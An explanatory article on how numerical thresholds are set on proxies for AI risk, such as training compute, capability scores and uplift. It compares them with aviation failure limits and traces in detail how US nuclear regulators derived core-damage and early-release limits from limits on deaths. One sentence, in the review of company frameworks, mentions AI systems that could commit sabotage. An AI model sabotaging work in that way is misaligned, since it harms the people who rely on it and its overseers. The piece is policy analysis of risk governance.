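# Proxy metrics with numerical acceptance thresholds in AI risk evaluation

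## What AI risk thresholds can be set on

Before an AI model is released, evaluators cannot measure the harm it will do, so they measure a proxy, such as the amount of computation used to train the model or its score on a test. They compare the result with an acceptance threshold, a value fixed in advance that separates acceptable results from those that call for action, which may mean more testing, stronger safeguards or no release. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used numerical limits of this sort for decades, but the practice is only a few years old in AI.

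A developer deciding whether to release a newly trained model can count the operations used in training, test the model for dangerous skills, run trials with volunteers, or estimate how much damage criminals might do with it. The developer must choose which of these numbers to compare with a limit and how high to set that limit.

The question of what to set thresholds on arises mainly for frontier AI, which the Frontier AI Safety Commitments define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made these commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and assess whether its models had crossed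 them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and do not specify what a threshold should measure. Companies may use capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and the setting of use, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined risk for its 166 expert participants as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A limit on risk needs to specify both, because few people would regard a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths as the same risk as the certainty of 10 deaths, even though the average number of deaths is the same.

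### The chain from computation to harm

Several steps lie between training a model and anyone's loss, and a developer could in principle put a threshold at any of them.

| Step | What the number describes | How a developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Counts or calculates it, even before training ends |
| Capability | Tasks the model can do | Runs tests on the model |
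| Uplift | How much better a person does a task with the model than without it | Runs trials with people |
| Harmful event | How often someone succeeds in an attack or other misuse | Estimates it before release |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries, money lost | Estimates it before release |

Each step makes the next more likely, but only under conditions. More computation has so far tended to produce more capable models. A capable model gives uplift only to someone who could not get equally good help elsewhere. Uplift leads to an attack only if the person wants to attack, and the damage then depends on the victim's defences and on how quickly anyone responds. (A model that acts on its own, with no user to help, skips the uplift step.)

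The numbers further along the chain are more relevant but harder to get. A developer can take the first from its own records and produce the second in its laboratory. The last two depend on facts about the outside world, such as how many criminals there are, what they want, and how well hospitals and banks protect themselves. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out such outside factors. Estimates of harm have to include them, but the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that reliable methods for making those estimates are lacking.

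### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold, each at a different place on this chain. A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. A capability threshold describes abilities beyond which a system would pose too much risk. A risk threshold states how much risk would be too much. In the paper's example of a risk threshold, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points.

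Some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a capability paired with the safeguards adequate to it, as Schuett and colleagues did in their survey. Others mean the capability alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing the threshold. Here the term means a level of model capability at which added safeguards become necessary. A model with adequate safeguards can therefore be over its capability threshold and still be fit for release.

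*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a hybrid type called outcome-based thresholds. These specify an intolerable outcome and scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring it about. Evaluators then test whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The definition includes harm but doesn't require a probability for it.

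In practice, most thresholds are set on proxies for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Company thresholds remain largely qualitative or based on capabilities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Even when a company specifies the severity of a harm, it may not specify the probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one framework that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to any specific risk.

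### One model under three thresholds

An invented example, with invented numbers throughout, shows how the three kinds can give different answers about the same model.

Suppose the compute threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a model took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train. Exceeding the threshold is a reason for the developer to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether the model can hack or poses any other particular danger. If a rival trains a smaller model more efficiently, with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, that model escapes scrutiny even if it hacks just as well. The Frontier Model Forum gives this kind of miss as a reason to use compute at best as a first filter.

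Next the developer tests the model on 50 hacking tasks, with the capability threshold set at 30 tasks solved. The model solves 33, so it needs safeguards. The developer also runs a trial in which volunteers try to break into a simulated company network. One in ten succeeds without the model and one in four with it, an uplift of 2.5 times.

The risk threshold is this: the yearly chance that criminals cause an attack costing at least $1 billion must not rise by more than one percentage point because of the model. To compare the model with that limit, the developer needs numbers that no test of the model can supply. Say that criminals make ten attempts a year on targets large enough, and that each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success without the model. The chance of at least one success in a year is then

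1 − (1 − 0.002)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.0 percent.

If the uplift from the trial carries over to real attacks, which is a large assumption, each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success with the model's help. The yearly chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>10</sup>, or about 4.9 percent. This is a rise of 2.9 percentage points, nearly three times the limit.

If safeguards deny the model's help to criminals in eight attempts out of ten, those eight keep the old odds and the other two have the new ones. The yearly chance is then about 2.6 percent, a rise of 0.6 points, and the model passes. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent and the risk after them residual. The Seoul commitments concern residual risk, so on that basis the developer could release a model that exceeds both its compute and capability thresholds.

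That pass depends on a guess about how many attempts criminals make each year. If they make forty instead of ten, the rise with the same safeguards is about 2.2 points and the model fails, even though it is unchanged and still solves 33 tasks out of 50.

The threshold here limits marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it, so the result also depends on the baseline. If a competitor's product had already raised the success rate of each attempt to 0.45 percent, the new model would add only about half a point even with no safeguards. Developers use different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, so two companies could report the same increase in risk and mean different things by it.

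### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries set limits on events much closer to the final harm. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, applies a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour to each "catastrophic failure condition" in large aircraft. This is a failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is on failures per hour rather than deaths, although deaths determine which failures it covers.

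The number goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. That left one in ten million for all system failures together. Checking that total failure by failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

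10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight-hour.

The hundred was an assumption, and the tenth a rough estimate. The result has nonetheless lasted for decades.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states its limits in deaths. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* set two levels for the yearly risk of death that accidents at a site pose to a person outside it. ONR expects a site to keep this risk below 1 in 10,000, and its inspectors need not seek further improvements once it is below 1 in a million. Both figures cover all potential accidents at all the site's facilities combined. ONR also has a target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, with levels of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year.

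In a July consultation on revising these principles, ONR (2026) proposed calling the figures "risk indicators" instead of "numerical targets". The final text is due by the end of the year. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the individual risk of death.

Both industries limit an absolute level of risk, whereas the hacking example limits an increase. Specialists disagree about whether AI could have limits like theirs. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a meeting of nuclear, aviation and AI specialists, where participants pointed out that the risks of frontier models are hard to estimate because the models keep changing, have a short record of past incidents and serve many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.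 This partly answers the objection about the short record. It answers the objection about many purposes less well, because a reactor has one job and a fixed site, and analysts can list most of the ways in which it might hurt people.

### Harm units, observed numbers and surrogates

A number used for a threshold can be direct because it measures something people care about, such as deaths, or because it was observed rather than estimated. Some numbers are direct in only one of these senses. The score of 33 out of 50 was observed, but a solved test task is not itself a harm. The rise of 0.6 points in the chance of a billion-dollar attack does describe a harm people care about, but it is an estimate.

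The aviation and nuclear figures are calculated too. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would log 90 million hours in thirty years, and a failure at the FAA's limiting rate would have only about a 9 percent chance of happening even once in that time, so no one could tell from watching the fleet whether the design met the limit. Manufacturers instead calculate the figure from component failure rates and other evidence. The FAA counts a result within the limit as evidence of compliance, but not necessarily as sufficient evidence. For the UK limit, analysts choose a location for a hypothetical person, then estimate the dose that an accident would deliver there, allowing for wind, weather and protective measures. A limit in units of harm therefore still depends on proxies, because they are used to calculate the harm.

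Whether the proxy has been connected to a limit on harm matters more. Here, a surrogate is a proxy whose acceptance value was derived from such a limit or tested against one. For example, besides limiting the risk of death, ONR limits how often accidents at a single facility may expose a person off the site to a given dose of radiation. The predicted frequency of a dose above 1,000 millisieverts, for instance, should be no more than once in 10,000 years. ONR derived these dose limits from its limit on the risk of death and then checked them. A facility that only just met all the upper limits would give a person outside the site a yearly risk of death of at most about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of what ONR accepts for the whole site.

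The invented threshold of 30 hacking tasks has no such basis. To turn it into a surrogate, the developer would have to work backwards from the risk threshold, as US nuclear regulators worked back from deaths to damage in the reactor core. The limit permits a rise of at most one percentage point, from 2.0 to 3.0 percent a year. With ten attempts a year and no safeguards, the success rate of each attempt may then rise from 0.2 to about 0.3 percent, an uplift of 1.5 times. Suppose trials with several models showed that those solving about 20 of the 50 tasks gave that much uplift. The capability threshold should then be 20, and a threshold of 30, chosen because it seemed prudent, would be too lenient. With forty attempts a year, the permissible uplift falls to about 1.1 times, and even 20 would be too high.

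## How nuclear regulators derived limits on core damage from limits on deaths

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has limits on the risk that a reactor accident kills someone who lives nearby. In routine decisions, its staff instead look at how often the plant's fuel would suffer severe damage, and how often a large amount of radioactivity would escape before the neighbours could leave. The limits on these two events are surrogates, and a short calculation connects each of them to a limit on deaths. However, the limit on fuel damage is older than the limits on deaths that now justify it, and regulators spent seven years on a stricter limit for releases before they gave up trying to define it.

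### Core damage, containment and release

Most power reactors hold their uranium fuel in metal tubes under water. Splitting atoms leaves highly radioactive fragments in the fuel, and these keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. Core damage occurs when the water stops carrying that heat away and the fuel overheats and melts, releasing the fragments. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

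Core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. The reactor sits inside a containment, a strong and nearly airtight building that can hold what escapes from the fuel. People outside receive a dangerous dose only if the containment fails or if radioactive material escapes through a route around it, called a bypass, such as a pipe that leads to another building. Little radioactivity got out at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, even though much of the core melted, but a great deal got out at Chernobyl in 1986.

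The harm from a radioactive release depends on its size and timing, since a cloud that arrives after people have left cannot kill them immediately. The large early release frequency (LERF) is the expected number of large releases per reactor-year that occur before people nearby have had time to evacuate.

### The safety goals, 1980 to 1986

American law has required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power since 1954 without defining the term. Until 1975, regulators had no method for calculating a reactor's risk and relied on cautious engineering assumptions instead, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history.

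Even so, a few people proposed numerical limits. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested limiting how often accidents could happen, based on how much radioactive iodine they released. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, proposed that serious accidents, meaning ones about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

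The accident at Three Mile Island prompted work on these suggestions. The presidential commission on the accident recommended that NRC explain its aims better, and in October 1980 the advisory committee sent NRC a trial set of goals. The committee proposed limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor, on the risk to the most exposed individual and on total deaths. It also proposed a test of whether further safety measures were worth their cost, and gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Each limit had an upper number, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower number to aim for. For example, a plant should cause no more than ten delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two, for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant with the same output would kill between 10 and 200 people.

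The committee's goal for large-scale fuel melting was a chance of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a reactor did much better, because the risks from sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures are hard to calculate. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, since two moderately small probabilities, one for each barrier, are easier to defend than a single very small one.

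The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, reached the same figure of 1 in 10,000 by different reasoning. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to occur no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. (Two hundred reactors exactly at the limit would average one such accident every fifty years.) Its reasons included the industry's financial losses and the stress such accidents cause people nearby. Neither group derived the figure from a limit on deaths.

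The NRC published draft goals in 1982 and adopted a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial. The trial policy set limits on the risk of death and kept a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of core melt, which was subordinate to the limits on the risk of death. During the trial, the NRC still licensed plants solely on whether they complied with its regulations. Its staff compared some past decisions with the goals and found the decisions generally consistent with them, though the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

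The final policy of August 1986 sets two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. The NRC dropped the cost test from the policy and replaced the core-melt limit with a general aim of reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would happen at an American plant.

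### One-tenth of one percent

To judge whether plants meet the two goals, the 1986 policy has two numerical limits, known as the quantitative health objectives:

- **Prompt death.** For an average individual within 1 mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
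- **Cancer death.** For the population within 10 miles, the risk of death from cancer due to the plant's operation should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The NRC thought 0.1 percent was low enough that people who lived or worked near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but it didn't regard the figure as the point at which a risk becomes significant.

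The distances matter because both limits apply to averages. The 1983 policy averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the many people far from the plant would have lowered the average because their doses would be small. The advisory committee preferred 10 miles. It also pointed out that the cancer limit was a limit on individual risk, because it did not depend on how many people were exposed. A plant beside a city has the same limit as one in a desert. Neither limit covers injuries, contaminated land or financial losses.

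Turning the percentages into numbers requires the background death rates. NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure*, a research report from 2007, uses an accident death rate of about 5 in 10,000 per year and a cancer death rate of about 2 in 1,000:

prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or 5 in 10 million per year

cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or 2 in a million per year.

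These rates have since changed. The accident figure dates from the mid-1970s, when road deaths made up about half of it, according to *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favours new reactor designs. By 2022 accidents killed 6.8 in 10,000 Americans a year, mainly because of drug overdoses, which arguably are not accidents to which people are "generally exposed". Cancer deaths fell from 2 in 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 1,000 in 2022. If the NRC recalculated the cancer limit from the 2022 rate, the limit would become 30 percent stricter without any change in reactors. The cancer death rate also varies by state, from 1.16 in 1,000 in Utah to 1.78 in Mississippi.

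### Why a limit on deaths was hard to use at each plant

To find out whether a plant meets the health objectives, analysts need a complete probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of equipment and people to calculate how often accident sequences occur and what they cause. The assessment has three levels. At Level 1, analysts estimate how often each sequence leads to core damage. At Level 2, they work out whether the containment would fail and how much radioactive material would escape. At Level 3, they estimate the harm to people outside the plant, which depends on the weather, the population, the evacuation and the effect of each dose on the body.

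Each level takes more work than the last, and its results are less certain. Many regulatory decisions concern a small change to a plant, so staff need to know how much the change affects risk. NRC judged it impractical to do a full assessment for every such decision. The advisory committee had reached much the same view in 1996, writing that NRC could not rely on the health objectives alone for routine use at individual plants.

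In 1987 the committee had proposed avoiding the problem by arranging the goals in a hierarchy, with broad aims at the top and quantities that engineers could calculate at the bottom. NRC staff recommended a similar hierarchy in 1989.

| Level | What it concerns | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two goals in words | No significant additional risk |
| 2 | Deaths | 5 in 10 million (prompt) and 2 in a million (cancer) per year |
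| 3 | Large release | Less than 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| 4 | Core damage | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| 4 | Containment | Less than 1 chance in 10 of a large release after core melt |

Each level was supposed to be simpler than the one above it and consistent with it, without becoming a new, stricter policy. Level 3 came from the 1986 policy, in which NRC proposed the one-in-a-million figure as a guideline for its staff to examine. NRC had just removed the 1 in 10,000 figure for core damage from its policy, but the figure returned at the lowest level of the hierarchy, and in 1990 the Commission called it a very useful benchmark.

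The lower levels did not quite fit together. A plant that only just met both Level 4 objectives would have a large release with a frequency of

10<sup>−4</sup> × 0.1 = 10<sup>−5</sup> per reactor-year,

ten times the limit at Level 3. To meet that limit as well, its containment would have to hold in 99 core melts out of 100. The committee described its one-in-ten objective as a minimum, so it did not expect the two levels to agree exactly.

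It also wanted a Level 4 objective for how well people ran the plant, because the methods of the time mostly assessed the plant's design, but it had no measure to propose. In 1990 the Commission agreed that good operation was vital to safety, but said that no one could quantify it as they could the other objectives. The surrogates that remained include no separate number for the quality of operation.

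### Working back from deaths

Suppose that G is the limit on a person's yearly risk of death, and that an accident of some kind happens F times a year on average. Let c be the conditional probability of harm, which here means the chance that the person dies if the accident happens. The person's yearly risk from the accident is F × c, so the plant is within the limit if

F × c ≤ G, or F ≤ G ÷ c.

Policy determines G, while physics, medicine and geography determine c. After analysts calculate c for a bad enough case, they can use it to set a limit on F and don't have to repeat the Level 3 work.

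For prompt deaths, the relevant accident is a large early release. Radiation kills quickly only at high doses, and NRC's calculations treat the risk of prompt death as zero below a threshold, such as 150 rem to the bone marrow. A small release, or one that arrives after an effective evacuation, therefore adds nothing to this risk. NRC took the value of c from Surry, a plant in Virginia and one of five in a large risk study that the agency completed in 1990. In the worst early release, with a big hole in the containment and people still at home, an average individual within a mile had about a 3 percent chance of dying promptly. With G at 5 in 10 million,

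F ≤ 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per reactor-year.

Rounded down, this is 1 in 100,000, the limit on LERF.

Cancer deaths call for a different event, because evacuation does not prevent all of them. People can take in a dose before they leave, and later from contaminated ground and food. NRC assumed the worst about the containment, namely that it was open, so that every case of core damage led to a large release. The chance of a large release given core damage is then 1, and the limit falls directly on core damage. For the chance that an average person within 10 miles would die of cancer as a result, NRC used 4 in 1,000, which it chose from the pessimistic end of a very uncertain range. With G at 2 in a million,

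F ≤ 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ÷ (1 × 0.004) = 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per reactor-year.

The limit on CDF is 1 in 10,000, a fifth of that.

| | LERF | CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Death that it stands for | Prompt, within 1 mile | Cancer, within 10 miles |
| Limit on that risk, G | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Chance of death given the event, c | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Highest frequency allowed, G ÷ c | 1.7 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
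| Limit in use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk of death at that limit | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Margin | About 2 | 5 |

Staff proposed the LERF limit of 1 in 100,000 in 1997 because existing risk assessments indicated that a plant needed about that value to meet the limit on prompt deaths. The core damage limit of 1 in 10,000, by contrast, had circulated since 1980, and the calculation shows only that it is strict enough to meet the cancer limit. Deriving it from the cancer limit alone would have given 5 in 10,000.

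### How much margin the surrogates leave

Margins of 2 and 5 look small compared with the uncertainty in risk assessment. In NRC's study of the five plants, the 95th percentile of the core damage estimates was between ten and a hundred times the 5th. NRC compares the mean of such a distribution with its limits, so a plant can pass even if part of the distribution exceeds them.

However, NRC's choice of c added a lot of hidden caution. In White's list of the release categories behind the Surry figures, the one with the 4-in-1,000 chance of cancer death had an estimated frequency of less than one in a billion per year and contributed about 0.2 percent of the plant's cancer risk. For prompt deaths, the seven categories that contributed most had a frequency-weighted average c of about 1.1 percent, roughly a third of the value that NRC used. White's figures add up to a prompt-death risk near Surry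 of about 1.6 in 100 million per year, thirty times below the limit, and a cancer risk more than a thousand times below its limit.

White objects that the derivation relies on one accident sequence dominating the risk, when at Surry none did. The largest contributed 24 percent of the risk of prompt death. This objection is weaker than it looks. A plant's total risk is the sum of F × c over all sequences, and if c<sub>max</sub> is the highest value of c, then

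F<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ c<sub>max</sub> × (F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub> + …).

A limit on the total frequency therefore keeps the total risk below G however the accidents are divided among the categories, as long as c is the worst case. One category at Surry had a slightly higher value than NRC used, 3.4 percent instead of about 3. Even with that value, a plant at the LERF limit would have a risk of 3.4 in 10 million, which is still under 5 in 10 million.

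His other objection, that the values all come from one plant, is harder to answer. A site with different weather or slower evacuation would have a different c. NRC also took its values from accidents that begin inside the plant, whereas an earthquake might damage the reactor and block the roads at once. And Surry is a large water-cooled reactor of 2,441 thermal megawatts, while White mentions microreactors of about 5 megawatts, which would hold several orders of magnitude less radioactive material. If c for cancer deaths were only a hundred times smaller, the same arithmetic would permit core damage once every twenty years, which no owner would accept. NRC warned that the two surrogates may not be appropriate for reactors that differ substantially from current ones, and that new designs have few Level 3 assessments to derive replacements from.

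### The large release that nobody could define

The 1986 policy's one-in-a-million guideline for large releases was meant to be the main link between limits on deaths and limits on the plant itself, but the policy didn't define a large release. In 1989 the NRC's staff suggested defining it as a release that could cause an early death off the site. The Commission rejected this in 1990 because whether a release counted as large would depend on who lived near the plant and on the wind direction, and it wanted a definition based only on the release. The Commission knew the guideline was stricter than the health objectives but believed the difference was within a factor of ten.

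That December, NRC's executive director, James Taylor, presented two alternatives in *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale* (Taylor, 1990). He first considered defining a large release as any release from an accident with severe core damage, a breach of the reactor's cooling system, and early failure or significant bypass of the containment. This definition would not require anyone to calculate how much material escaped, but people would have to agree on what "early" meant and whether to count from the start of the accident or from the moment the molten core broke through the reactor vessel. They would also have to decide how much leakage amounted to failure, and how to treat a bypass through water, which traps much of the radioactive material. A bypass of that kind occurred at Three Mile Island, and few people would call the resulting release large.

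Whether the Surry plant met the guideline depended on which containment bypasses people considered significant. Draft results estimated the frequency of core damage with early containment failure at 3 in 10 million per year, comfortably within the guideline, and that of core melt with containment bypass at 5 in a million per year, five times the guideline. Either way, the plant was well within the limits set by the health objectives.

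Taylor preferred to define a large release by its size. Staff would calculate how much radioactive material would cause one or more early deaths at a representative site, either in curies, a unit of radioactivity, or as a fraction of what the core contained. Engineers at any plant could then compare its releases with this fixed amount without a Level 3 assessment. Taylor expected the amount to be larger than the release at Three Mile Island and possibly smaller than the one at Chernobyl. He also expected the definition to be only somewhat stricter than the health objectives, and thought the work would take six months.

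The Commission approved the plan, and the work took more than two years. According to NRC's history, the staff reported in May 1993 that with a frequency limit of one in a million, any definition of a large release would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

The inequality F × c ≤ G shows why. With F at 1 in a million and G at 5 in 10 million, the two limits agree only if c is one half, meaning every large release would have to kill half the people within a mile. In the worst early release at Surry, c was 3 percent, so a limit of 1 in a million would hold the risk of prompt death to 3 in 100 million, about 17 times below the objective. Taylor's definition would have included much smaller releases. At 1 in a million per year, a release just big enough to kill one of 1,000 people living within a mile would give each of them a risk of 1 in a billion, 500 times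 below the objective.

NRC could have kept the definition and relaxed the frequency, but its advisory committee saw no point in that. The committee wrote in April 1993 that a large-release limit would either replace the existing goals or, if staff made it consistent with the health objectives, be redundant. It thought a CDF of 1 in 10,000 and a one-in-ten chance of containment failure were adequate surrogates by themselves and easy to understand. In June the Commission agreed to end the work.

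### How LERF took its place

The replacement came from the industry. In August 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, introduced the term "large early release frequency" in a guide to using risk assessments. The guide stipulated answers to several of the questions that had troubled Taylor. A release counted if the containment had a hole big enough to let out its whole contents within an hour, the hole opened no later than four hours after the core broke through the vessel, and no water filtered the release. An unfiltered release that bypassed the containment during core damage also counted.

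NRC's staff adopted the term "large early release" in 1997 but defined it more loosely, as a significant, unmitigated release that could cause prompt health effects and that occurs before people nearby have been effectively evacuated. This made the metric depend partly on the site again, which the Commission had tried to eliminate, because how soon an evacuation becomes effective varies from place to place. The staff also raised the limit from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, to match the limit on prompt deaths without undue conservatism. The new limit equals the product of the committee's two objectives, 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 10 for containment.

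Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the limits on core damage frequency and large early release frequency (LERF) into draft guidance on changes to existing plants. If a plant exceeded either limit, they expected its owner to propose only changes that did not raise that number. A plant with a LERF between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year would receive more attention from NRC's managers, which the staff saw as a way to respect the old guideline's intent. NRC kept using large release frequency for new reactors, and in 2012 it decided that each should switch to LERF by the time it first loaded fuel.

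In 2000 NRC staff recommended adding both surrogates to the safety goal policy and deleting the one-in-a-million guideline. The Commission agreed to add them, but in 2001 it refused to issue the revised text, choosing to wait for a more thorough revision. As of August 2025 the policy was unchanged from 1986. It still included a limit on "large releases", a term NRC had been unable to define, and omitted the limits on core damage and early release that its staff used.

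## The proxy thresholds now applied to frontier AI

Few of the thresholds that applied to frontier AI in late 2026 allow the kind of check that the NRC's do, where one division is enough to compare the limit on early releases with the limit on deaths. Lawmakers set their thresholds on training compute, the measure furthest from harm, while developers mostly use capabilities, which they describe in words and turn into numbers, if at all, when they test a model.

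### Training compute in law

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

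California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers of models above it must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

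A developer can work out in advance which laws will apply. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

This model would be at nearly twice the European figure and less than a fifth of the American one. Both figures only select developers for closer attention, so the difference doesn't mean that Europeans and Californians disagree about how dangerous the model is. In Europe the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the figure on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. SB 53 contains no presumption of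 danger and mainly requires developers to disclose information.

The thresholds also go out of date. As training becomes more efficient, more of the models the rules are meant to cover stay below a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips let more developers of ordinary models exceed it. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year.

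### Capability thresholds in words

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels, matched each with safeguards, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, such frameworks later served as a foundation for the laws in Europe, California and New York.

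Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8. Of its four thresholds, the one for automated research includes numbers, and the other three are entirely or almost entirely verbal. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The third verbal threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely.

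OpenAI uses two capability levels in each area of risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with a High capability, and also during development for models with a Critical capability.

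Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the framework it published in September 2025, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added another kind of level, tracked capability levels, in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025).

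| Developer | Area | Where the threshold lies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic training |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replacement of rare experts |
| OpenAI | Hacking, High | Removal of bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale |
| OpenAI | Hacking, Critical | New attacks on many well-protected systems with no one guiding each step |
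| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a limit on harm, since expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. However, a threshold on expected harm requires an amount, and "severe scale" doesn't specify one.

The other thresholds are vague about how many people a model must help, and by how much. When OpenAI published its framework, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat or 100 percent of them. If a million people had the necessary background, that range would run from a hundred potential attackers to a million. The article also objected that OpenAI's threshold for hacking required a model to automate attacks, when a model might make human hackers far more effective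 well before it could do that.

Anthropic has put some numbers in the footnotes to its threshold for novel weapons. The experts are a small group, for example hundreds of people in the world. The weapons are those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and a team pursuing them might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with those it would have if the best AI models were still those of 2023. This fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. OpenAI similarly uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for novices. These details narrow the range of reasonable readings, but two evaluators could still disagree, given the same test results, about whether a model can substitute for an expert.

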